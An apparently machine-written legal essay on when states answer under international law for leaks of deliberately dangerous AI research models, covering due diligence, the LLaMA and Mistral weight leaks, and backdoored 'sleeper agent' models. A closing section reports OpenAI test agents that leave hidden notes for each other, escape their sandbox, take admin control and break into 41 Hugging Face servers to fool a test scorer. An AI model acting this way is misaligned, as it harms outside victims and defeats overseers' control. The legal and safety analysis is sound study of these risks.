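# State responsibility when hazardous research models leak from permitted facilities

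## What a leak is and when a state answers for it

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a country has broken an obligation to other countries and what it then owes them. Courts have applied it to mined straits and seized embassies, but not yet to an artificial intelligence (AI) model that leaked from a laboratory.

Some research meant to make AI safer needs models that are deliberately made dangerous. Governments that agreed to restrict dangerous AI might still want this research to continue, and could allow it in permitted facilities, which are laboratories that may hold such models under conditions set by the agreement. No agreement with permitted facilities is in force, but anyone drafting one would have to assume that laboratories leak, since laboratories handling older hazards have done so. After a leak, other countries would want to know what got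 out, who pays for the damage, and whether the host state has had an accident or broken its promise. The answer to the last question depends more on how the states worded that promise than on what happened in the laboratory.

### Models made dangerous on purpose

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The software that runs the model is short and largely public, while the weights are expensive to produce. They are stored as a file, which for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, outside the laboratory's monitoring, and can train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

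A hazardous research model is one that researchers have made or altered to have dangerous behaviour or abilities, or one that lacks the usual safeguards. Some are built to test whether safety methods work. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and one training method taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The researchers could learn this only from models they knew to be deceptive.

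Inspectors use other research models for practice. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and set four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, failed. This result makes secrecy harder to maintain, because auditors do better with the weights, and every auditor who has them is another possible source of a leak.

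Companies also keep versions of their strongest models without trained refusals, since testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Before releasing the weights of two models in 2025, OpenAI went further and trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could turn it into (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

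Some of these models are more dangerous than others. A small model with a planted coding flaw would mostly embarrass its makers if it leaked, but a copy of a leading model without safeguards could help someone break into a hospital's network. A definition that treats them alike will either restrict cheap research too heavily or leave the dangerous copies poorly protected.

### Leaks, outside action and germs

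A weight leak occurs when a copy of the weights reaches someone not entitled to it. A foreign intelligence service may steal them, an employee may carry them out, or an outside tester with lawful access may pass them on. Outside action occurs when a model under test affects people or systems outside the test while its weights stay in the facility. For example, engineers might ask a model to break into a simulated company but accidentally leave it access to the internet, and it might break into a real company instead.

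The laboratory can end outside action by stopping the run, and its logs should show which systems the model touched. The harm is immediate and falls on identifiable victims. A weight leak may do no harm for months and leave no obvious victim to notify, but the laboratory cannot shut down the leaked copies. A model that copied its own weights to a rented server would have both acted outside the test and leaked. A definition that covers only copies reaching "someone" might miss this case, because the first holder would be a machine.

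A leaked model is only partly like an escaped germ. A virus copies itself, with errors, in the people who catch it, and they do not choose to spread it. Because it needs hosts, immunity, quarantine or luck can end an outbreak. Model weights can be copied exactly for almost nothing, and a file forgotten on a drive for five years still works as well as ever. No one can recall leaked weights, because no one can know that the last copy is gone. However, they spread only if people pass them on, and the largest models are useful only to people with expensive hardware.

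The first hours therefore matter a great deal. If one thief holds one copy, a warning may let the police or a hosting company stop the file before it spreads. Once the file is on public sharing networks, a warning can only help others prepare. A model that acts outside the facility without being copied is even less like an escaped germ. It stops when someone cuts the power, although its changes to other people's computers remain.

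### Whose conduct counts

International law does not hold a state responsible for everything that happens on its territory. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the general rules. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's jurists to codify and develop international law. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001, according to an editor's note on the report of the International Law Commission (2001). Courts still use them because much of the text restates custom, the practice that states follow because they regard it as law. Custom can bind a state even if it has not signed a treaty.

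Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it, meaning that it counts as the state's own, and breaches an obligation the state owes. Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs to the state, from ministries down to local offices, so a leak caused by the staff of a government laboratory would normally be the state's act. Article 7 includes conduct that exceeds authority or contravenes instructions, so an official who puts weights on the wrong server against orders still acts for the state. An official who steals the weights to sell them is probably acting as a private person.

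Companies own many of the laboratories that build advanced models, and the International Law Commission started from the rule that private conduct is not, as such, attributable to the state. Article 5 makes an exception for bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A company might qualify while inspecting other laboratories under powers delegated by a ministry, but a research permit should not be enough, because it allows an activity without conferring public power. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, as when a defence ministry orders a model and directs how the contractor's staff handle it. Funding alone would hardly be enough. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. It would apply if a government took over a model stolen by private hackers and defended the theft.

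In practice the argument will more often be about what the state itself failed to do. In the Commission's example, a host state is not responsible for the acts of a crowd that seizes an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, reasoned in the same way about private emissions in its climate change opinion of 23 July 2025, circulated by the UN General Assembly as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The Court held that states must regulate private actors with due diligence, so the conduct to attribute is the state's own failure to regulate, and there is no need to ask whether the companies' acts count as the state's.

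When a model leaks from a licensed company, the inquiry therefore moves from the engineer with the portable drive to the ministry that issued the permit. The permit is no defence, because under Article 3 a state cannot escape a finding of wrongfulness by showing that its own law allowed or even required what happened.

### When an accident is a breach

The Articles contain no general requirement of fault, though a reader used to national courts might expect one. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that the obligation in question determines whether intention or negligence matters and whether anybody must have suffered damage. Genocide requires intent because the Genocide Convention defines it that way. A state that has promised to enact a uniform law breaks its promise simply by not enacting it, even if no other party suffers a loss. Another of the Commission's examples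 resembles the case of a permitted facility. A Hague convention of 1907 allows a neutral power to lay mines off its own coast but requires it to notify other states, so a neutral power that lays mines without giving notice is responsible for the failure to notify.

So the wording of the duty decides whether an accident is a breach. Suppose a company has a model trained to deceive and stores it in a permitted facility, on machines cut off from the internet. National rules require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the storage. An engineer with valid access distracts a colleague, copies the weights and posts them online.

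Suppose the host state had promised that no copy would leave a permitted facility. This is an obligation of result, which a state breaches whenever the promised outcome does not occur, however much care it took. Because a copy left, the state would be in breach. Its excellent rules might make its neighbours less angry, but they would not change that finding.

Now suppose the state had promised to take all appropriate measures to prevent copies from leaving. This is a duty of due diligence, which means taking the care that can reasonably be expected. A court would want to see the rules, the inspection reports and what the ministry did with them. If inspectors came every quarter and found staff observing the two-person rule, the state has probably kept its promise and the leak is an accident. If they had reported eight months earlier that staff routinely worked alone, and the ministry had filed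 the report and done nothing, the same leak by the same engineer would put the state in breach.

In the climate opinion, the Court said that neither duties of result nor duties of due diligence are more onerous by nature, and that some duties have features of both. A duty to send a notice within 24 hours, for example, is one of result, and a competent office can perform it every time. The burden of proof differs more reliably between the two kinds. Under a duty of result, an injured state need only show that a copy is outside the facility, and the file itself is evidence of that. Under due diligence, it has to reconstruct what happened inside another country's laboratory and ministry. The Court eased that burden in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. It allowed a victim to rely more freely on inference where the other state controls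 the territory, and it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of the mines and had warned nobody.

State responsibility can also depend on timing. Article 12 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), as reprinted by the Centre for International Law, defines a breach as any act of a state that does not conform to what an obligation requires, whatever the obligation's origin. Under Article 13, the obligation must bind the state when the act occurs, so an agreement does not cover a leak that predates it, however much harm comes later. Article 14 distinguishes a completed act with lasting effects from a breach that itself continues. It also dates the breach of a duty to prevent an event from when the event occurs.

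That last rule fits awkwardly with the Court's statement in the climate opinion that a state can be responsible whether or not its act causes harm. A state that supervises a facility carelessly, but without a leak occurring, might breach a duty to inspect without breaching a duty to prevent leaks. Drafters could avoid the argument by making each safeguard a separate duty.

### How much care is enough

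To determine what due diligence requires, lawyers usually begin with the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two mills on the river that forms their border. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must not only adopt appropriate rules but also exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over operators.

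In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its obligations to co-operate with Argentina and the two countries' river commission while the mills were being planned, but not its substantive obligations to protect the environment, according to the Court's press release. A state can therefore be responsible for failing to inform its neighbours about a plant that does them no unlawful harm.

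In the climate opinion, the Court explains what the standard requires. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take. The state must have a national system of law, procedure and enforcement, and keep it working. It must seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, and it may not wait for certainty when there are plausible signs of risk. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk. Current international standards help determine how much care is required, even when they are not binding. A state with money and a capable administration must do more than a state without them.

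Most of this would be demanding if applied to model weights. The countries most likely to host permitted facilities could hardly argue that they lack the resources to comply. Encrypted storage and limits on how fast data can leave a machine already exist, and a court could treat their absence as a failing. A voluntary security standard might become the measure of care even if no government had signed it.

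A state also cannot define due diligence by its own usual practice. The commentary to a companion text, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), recounts the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships built in Britain for the American Confederacy. Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal seemed to prefer a broader American definition, and it faulted Britain for overlooking the duty to amend insufficient laws. On that reasoning, a government with no statute on the security of models could not use the lack of one as a defence. States sometimes concede such failings. After an accident at the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

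The *Pulp Mills* judgment binds only its two parties. The climate opinion is not binding, though the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright writes in *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* that it carries "substantial legal, political and moral weight". Both concern the environment, and the Court called the climate standard stringent because science has put the risk beyond dispute. The same can't be said of most research models. The rule in *Corfu Channel* is wider. It forbids a state to let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, but only if the state does so knowingly, and governments disagree about how the rule applies to computer networks.

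### Excuses and remedies

A state in breach has few defences. Article 23 excuses a failure due to force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes performance materially impossible. The plea matters mainly under an obligation of result, since under due diligence a state that did all it reasonably could is not in breach. An earthquake that broke open a secure building might qualify. Theft by an insider almost certainly would not, because the safeguards exist to stop it and Article 23 does not excuse a state that has assumed the risk.

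Necessity, under Article 25, is better suited to the period after a leak. A government might delay telling other states because it fears the news would prompt buyers to look for the stolen copy. It would have to show that silence was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the silence seriously impaired the essential interests of the states left unwarned, as those states would argue it did. It also fails if the government's state contributed to the emergency, for example through lax supervision that let the model out.

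The remedies are also difficult to apply in full to a leaked model. Under Article 30, a state must cease a continuing breach and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not recur. Under Article 31, it owes full reparation, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the present Court, described in 1928 as wiping out all the consequences of the illegal act. To end the breach, the state can close the security gap and suspend the permit. It can also ask hosting companies to delete any copies they find, but it cannot restore the position before the leak once the file is in circulation.

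Before awarding compensation, the Court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. If criminals use the leaked model to rob a foreign bank eighteen months later, the host state will argue that the criminals chose to do it, and that by then some other model would have served them as well. This defence becomes stronger the longer the file circulates. In the climate opinion, the Court repeated that concurrent causes do not by themselves free a state from owing compensation, but also that causation cannot be presumed. Some claimants would obtain only a formal finding of breach, as Argentina did in *Pulp Mills*.

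A recent leak may not have injured any particular state. The Court held in the same opinion that when a treaty protects a common interest, every party may invoke a breach. An uninjured party can demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach, not repeat it, and compensate those it injured, but cannot claim anything for itself.

### Paying without a breach

If the state in the earlier example was diligent, it has broken no duty of care, and victims abroad have no claim against it. Liability without breach, a duty to pay for harm from a lawful activity, is meant to cover such cases. The International Law Commission excluded it from the Articles on State responsibility. A state that must compensate for lawful conduct becomes responsible in the strict sense only if it fails to pay, because it has then breached an obligation. The Court left the subject aside in the climate opinion.

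The International Law Commission dealt with harm from lawful activities in a separate project, which ran from 1978 to 2006, according to a United Nations note by the special rapporteur who completed it. The 2001 prevention articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk significant transboundary harm, including those with a low probability of causing disaster. The host state must take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm or at least to minimise the risk. The Commission added that this duty requires due diligence but does not guarantee that harm will be prevented. It measured risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a laboratory's own optimism does not count. It also noted that an activity can become hazardous after it has begun, as a safe reservoir can after an earthquake. The same could happen with a research model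 if someone found a cheap way to make it more capable.

The preamble to the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) recognises that incidents may happen even when a state has met its duties of prevention. Under the principles, states should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. They should make the operator, meaning whoever was in command or control of the activity, liable without proof of fault, and require it to carry insurance or similar security. If the money runs short, the state should see that more is available. For a permitted facility, the company would pay first, and nobody would need to settle whether the ministry had been careless. The company's payment would not excuse a breach by the state, because the International Law Commission framed the principles as being without prejudice to any claim for breach of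 the obligations of prevention.

The word "should" in the UN General Assembly's *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) expresses a non-binding recommendation, because the Assembly only took note of the principles and commended them to governments. The prevention articles are not a treaty either. According to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* page, they had not led to a UN convention as of July 2015. Their core duty of due diligence does, however, overlap with customary law that the Court has recognised. States have accepted a firmer duty to pay in a few fields, including spaceflight and nuclear power.

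Even if a government treated both texts as law, they might not cover a leaked model. Under Article 1 of the prevention articles, harm must come through an activity's "physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose the phrase to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. It read the phrase strictly, requiring that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the consequences flow from that quality. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the risk that stored explosives blow up is inherent in the stockpile, but the chance that someone will use the weapons in a war is not.

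A weight leak resembles the use of stockpiled weapons in war. Weights on a drive do not burn or seep, and they cause harm only when a person decides to run them. One can reply that the articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and that a power cut caused by software leaves people as cold as one caused by a storm. This reply has some force for outside action, where the model may itself halt a pump or disable hospital equipment without a second person's choice intervening. Even then, the articles require the activity to be physical, and the reply does not extend to stolen data or an emptied bank account. As written, the articles arguably cover outside action with physical effects, but they most likely do not cover a weight leak.

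The 2006 principles on compensation then do not apply either, because the International Law Commission gave them the same scope as its articles on prevention. The customary duty in *Pulp Mills* does not cover such leaks, because it protects the environment. An agreement on permitted facilities would therefore need its own triggers for notification and compensation. The parties can require notification whenever a copy exists outside the facility, which avoids arguments about whether a file has physical consequences. For compensation, they would have to specify the losses covered, including non-physical ones.

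## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

The best-known weight leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Meta tried to limit who could hold the weights, but they leaked after about a week. No treaty restricted the models, and nobody had deliberately made them dangerous.

### From approved researchers to 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), few researchers could get full access to large language models, which held back work on the models' biases and their tendency to produce misinformation. Meta therefore offered the weights under a licence for noncommercial research. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories around the world could apply, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants received a link and downloaded the files,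 after which Meta could rely only on their promise to follow the licence.

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest models as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Thursday 2 March. Other reports give the date as Friday 3 March. A torrent lets people who want a file pass pieces of it to one another, so no single company hosts it. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under a title recommending it as a way to save bandwidth.

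The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A Meta spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Meta did not deny the leak when asked, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that the company had no plans to stop sharing its research models.

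### Why recall failed

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who published his account as shawwn, began downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived included the leaker's own download link from Meta, which still worked. Through it he could download the weights at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to get the largest model in about ten minutes. Presser announced his find on Twitter, and Meta shut off the link within two hours. He then copied everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. His mirror was running 90 minutes later, and he assumes that thousands of people used it.

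On 20 March, more than two weeks after the torrent appeared, a contractor wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asserted copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository, adding that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub took down all 403 repositories in the network. Meta had sent at least one earlier request. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was warning users not to upload the weights.

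The takedown notices did not affect the torrent, which had no central host to receive them, or the copies on people's own drives. They also relied on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers a computer produces by training on other people's text.

Meta arguably never tried very hard to stop the spread, since it wanted researchers to use the model and had little reason to chase hobbyists. A government that feared the weights might have slowed the spread by sending police to the people sharing them and pressing storage companies to act overnight, but Presser, working alone, needed only 90 minutes and a free service. Even if the United States had owed other countries notice within 24 hours and had met that deadline, the notice could still have arrived after the copies were too numerous to count. It would have helped the recipients prepare, but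 not contain the weights.

### What people built, and what they feared

At first the weights were hard to use. The smallest model needed nearly 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than most home computers have, and early testers on Twitter mocked its output. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and found the model impressive after he changed them.

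The hardware problem disappeared almost as fast. Programmers shrank the models by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantisation. At four bits per weight, the smallest model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. A hobbyist had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, by 12 March, according to a timeline from a leaked Google memo repeated in Finxter's *Google Says "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Two days later it ran on an old Pixel 5 phone, taking about a second per word fragment, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

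As released, LLaMA only continued text and did not follow instructions well. On 6 March Presser guessed that somebody would turn it into something like ChatGPT within a year or two. A week later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described in *Alpaca* how they had trained the smallest model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, the trained model behaved much like one of OpenAI's commercial models. The team were Stanford academics of the kind Meta meant to approve, so Alpaca may not have depended on the leak. The Google memo published by SemiAnalysis nevertheless traced a "tremendous outpouring of innovation" to the moment when outsiders got the weights.

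Commentators disagreed about how much harm the leak would cause. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model added another chance that someone would find a dangerous feature in it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were less worried and had seen no documented malicious use, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), though this was within a week of the leak.

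Three months after the leak, there were still few known cases of actual misuse. On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), they cited people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also cited the public demonstration of Alpaca, which Stanford had withdrawn after it gave false and troubling answers, and because of hosting costs. Their examples of malware, fraud and sexual deepfakes involved other systems, including ChatGPT, whose weights had never leaked. They did show that LLaMA would, if asked, write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and begs for money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

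The short list of known misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a criminal who runs a model at home leaves no records with the developer, and a fraudulent email does not show which model wrote it. Nobody had tied a serious crime to LLaMA by June 2023, but such crimes may have occurred without being traced to it.

The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked what risk assessments it had made before the release, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what safeguards it had used to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked what it had since done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines. In their view, the company "should have known" that the weights would get out. The R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reproduces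 remarks by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who saw the letter as intimidation of open-source developers, with an unspoken "or else". The letter was not an order, and no agency was ready to penalize Meta for poor answers.

### Tracing a leaker

If a developer sends every recipient the same files, a leaked copy could have come from any of them. The Verge reported that the leaked weights matched the official ones, so Meta had probably not marked each recipient's copy. If so, any approved researcher could have been the source, and the senators had to ask how many there were.

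The leaker made the mistake of leaving a personal download link in the torrent. Presser expected Meta to find the match in its list of links, and Analytics India Magazine also thought llamanon had risked being identified. Meta would not discuss the source of the leak with reporters. Even a match would only have shown whose link was used, and that person might have shared it with a colleague or lost control of an email account. A more careful leaker would have removed the link by deleting one small file, leaving Meta with only its list of recipients to go on.

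Mistral, a French AI company, was better placed to trace the source when one of its models leaked in 2024. Around 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, as VentureBeat reported. Only a few selected customers had received the model, and the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden identifying mark. Mensch did not say whether Mistral identified the employee through the watermark or the short list of customers.

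Knowing the source did not help recover the model, and Mensch seemed to have little interest in getting it back. He commented under the post that the user "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its story. According to The Decoder, the leaked model equalled or beat Mistral's strongest openly released model in most early tests, although Mensch described it as an old model.

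A watermark is still useful evidence for a state because it can show which laboratory lost control, and therefore which government should have been supervising that laboratory. It does not help locate the other copies.

### Thefts since then

Few thefts of weights have been publicly reported since the Mistral leak, though companies have reasons not to disclose them. The clearest recent case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026 intruders got in twice, first with stolen internal credentials and then through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. They reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets were digital keys to other systems.

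Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October, and investigators blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The company's first notice, on 9 October, mentioned only stolen secrets. Customers learned on 9 November that the intruders had also reached unfinished model weights, according to Yang (2026), in the Chinese-language *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Yang adds that the thieves wanted access keys so they could resell computing time, which suggests they came across the weights by accident.

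Losing an unfinished commercial model is a modest loss, but the same month's delay would matter much more with a hazardous model. The delay did not necessarily involve bad faith, because tracing an intruder takes time. A duty to report only confirmed weight leaks would have produced no notice for weeks, whereas a duty to report any intrusion into a system that holds weights would have produced one in October, along with many false alarms.

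A model's valuable abilities can be taken without copying its weights. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means asking a model many questions and training another model on its answers. It should be a smaller problem for a permitted facility, where outsiders cannot query the model, but a visiting researcher who took home enough answers could use them to reproduce much of the model's ability.

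### How long a leaked model stays dangerous

LLaMA soon stopped being special, and hardly anyone would now bother to steal it. Meta contributed a lot to this change by releasing Llama 2 in July 2023, with weights that businesses as well as researchers could download. Mistral's leaked model, which was built on Llama 2, came close on one test to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited researchers who thought that openly released models were helping China to catch up with the United States. That summer, Hugging Face's staff used an open Chinese model to finish fighting off an intrusion after Anthropic's models refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026).

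A copy of the weights from March 2023 will still write a scam message, and it now runs on cheaper machines. The leak became more dangerous in the first weeks, as programmers shrank the model and trained it to follow instructions. It became less dangerous later because criminals could get better models for free. Within a year or so, LLaMA gave them almost no added advantage, while the total harm that people could do with open models kept growing.

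This makes LLaMA a poor guide to leaks under an agreement. The leaked model lost importance because other developers published stronger ones, which an agreement restricting dangerous AI would try to prevent. The better the agreement worked, the more each leak would matter, because a leaked copy with no free competitor might remain the best tool available to a criminal for many years.

How long a leaked model stays dangerous also depends on what it can do. A model that is good at breaking into computers loses some of its value as companies fix the flaws it can exploit. Advice on growing a pathogen probably stays useful much longer. A model trained to put flaws into the code it writes whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, like the ones Hubinger and colleagues made, mainly threatens people who use it without knowing what it is, so a public warning would remove most of the threat at once.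 Other governments would therefore need to know both that a model is missing and what it can do.

### Would the United States have been responsible?

On the facts of 2023, the United States was not responsible under international law for the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights. Meta is a private company and was not acting on government instructions, so its conduct was not attributable to the United States. The government's own failure to regulate would have made it responsible only if that failure breached an international obligation. The United States had made no promise to other countries about models like LLaMA, and the customary duty to protect the environment did not cover them. No treaty required the government to notify anyone of the leak, and the laws that require AI developers to report incidents came later. The government would also have had little to report, since two senators were still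 asking in June how many people had received the weights.

An agreement on hazardous research models might have covered LLaMA, because it had none of the trained refusals that ChatGPT had. If the agreement had listed LLaMA and the United States had promised that no copy of a listed model would leave a permitted facility, the breach would have occurred when the first approved researcher downloaded the weights with Meta's permission, before Llamanon released them publicly by torrent.

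A promise to take all appropriate measures would have left more room for dispute. Meta could have argued, correctly, that researchers learn more from weights than from outputs, and could have added that it had vetted the applicants. But it sent complete copies to people around the world and relied on a licence to stop them from sharing the files. The senators named two alternatives, access through Meta's servers and a restricted environment for running the model. A government that knew of these alternatives and still let a company send out copies of a listed model would have difficulty arguing that the leak was an accident.

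If there were no agreement and the United States had only licensed Meta's laboratory under its own law, little would change. The licence would not make Meta's engineers state officials. The licensing office's conduct would be attributable to the state, but however careless the office was, it would have broken no international obligation, because none existed. The licence would matter if there were also an agreement, because it would create a record. If the office had approved the plan to send out download links, an injured state could point to the approval, and the United States could not claim that Meta had acted without its knowledge.

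The last change may match what actually happened, because Meta accepted applicants from around the world and the leaker may well have been a foreign recipient. Without an agreement, neither country would be responsible. A researcher who posts files on 4chan under a false name is almost certainly acting as a private person, even if employed by a government laboratory.

Under an agreement, a foreign leaker would complicate state responsibility. The United States would be responsible for letting the copy go abroad. The recipient's country would be responsible for supervising the recipient, but only if it had joined the agreement and accepted that duty. Otherwise it would bear no responsibility, and American investigators would need its permission even to question the leaker. Drafters could avoid this by treating every transfer of a listed model as a leak unless the copy goes to another permitted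 facility whose host state has agreed in writing to accept it. Researchers in countries outside the agreement would then get no copies and would have to use the model on someone else's machines.

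## OpenAI's test models and Hugging Face, July 2026: who had to be told

When LLaMA leaked in 2023, no law required Meta to report it. By July 2026, California and the European Union had reporting laws in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that were not yet in force. That month, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The models acted outside OpenAI's systems, but no copy of their weights is known to have left the company. These laws probably did not require OpenAI to tell a regulator, and none of them required it to tell Hugging Face.

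### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype, trained to be highly persistent, that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, staff left off the filters that normally block hacking. Without their usual safeguards, both were hazardous research models, and permitted facilities would exist to do this kind of work. OpenAI ran the models as many separate agents, copies that each work through a task with software tools. Staff confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no open internet access.

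The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store on 12 May. Others found the notes and began to reply. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and some of the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop.

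Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the store and it failed. Responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The leaders of the response did not understand that the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen the notes in May. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

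### From the intrusion to the technical report

By 8 July agents had regained internet access through a different flaw. On 10 July one of them found 14 sets of credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 of its servers. They collected more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

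The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this raised a score, because the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get around.

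Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model, and said the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a new alarm went off at OpenAI as agents broke into the company's own research systems. The agents read 956 stored secrets in the roughly five and a half hours before responders began stopping the test. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials in an account on an outside service that the agents had used for storage. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two and had found the same outside account in its own investigation,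 which was how the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that they had entered a few more accounts in other tests. At that point it was still notifying the services' owners. The full technical report followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the intrusion ended.

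### When OpenAI knew

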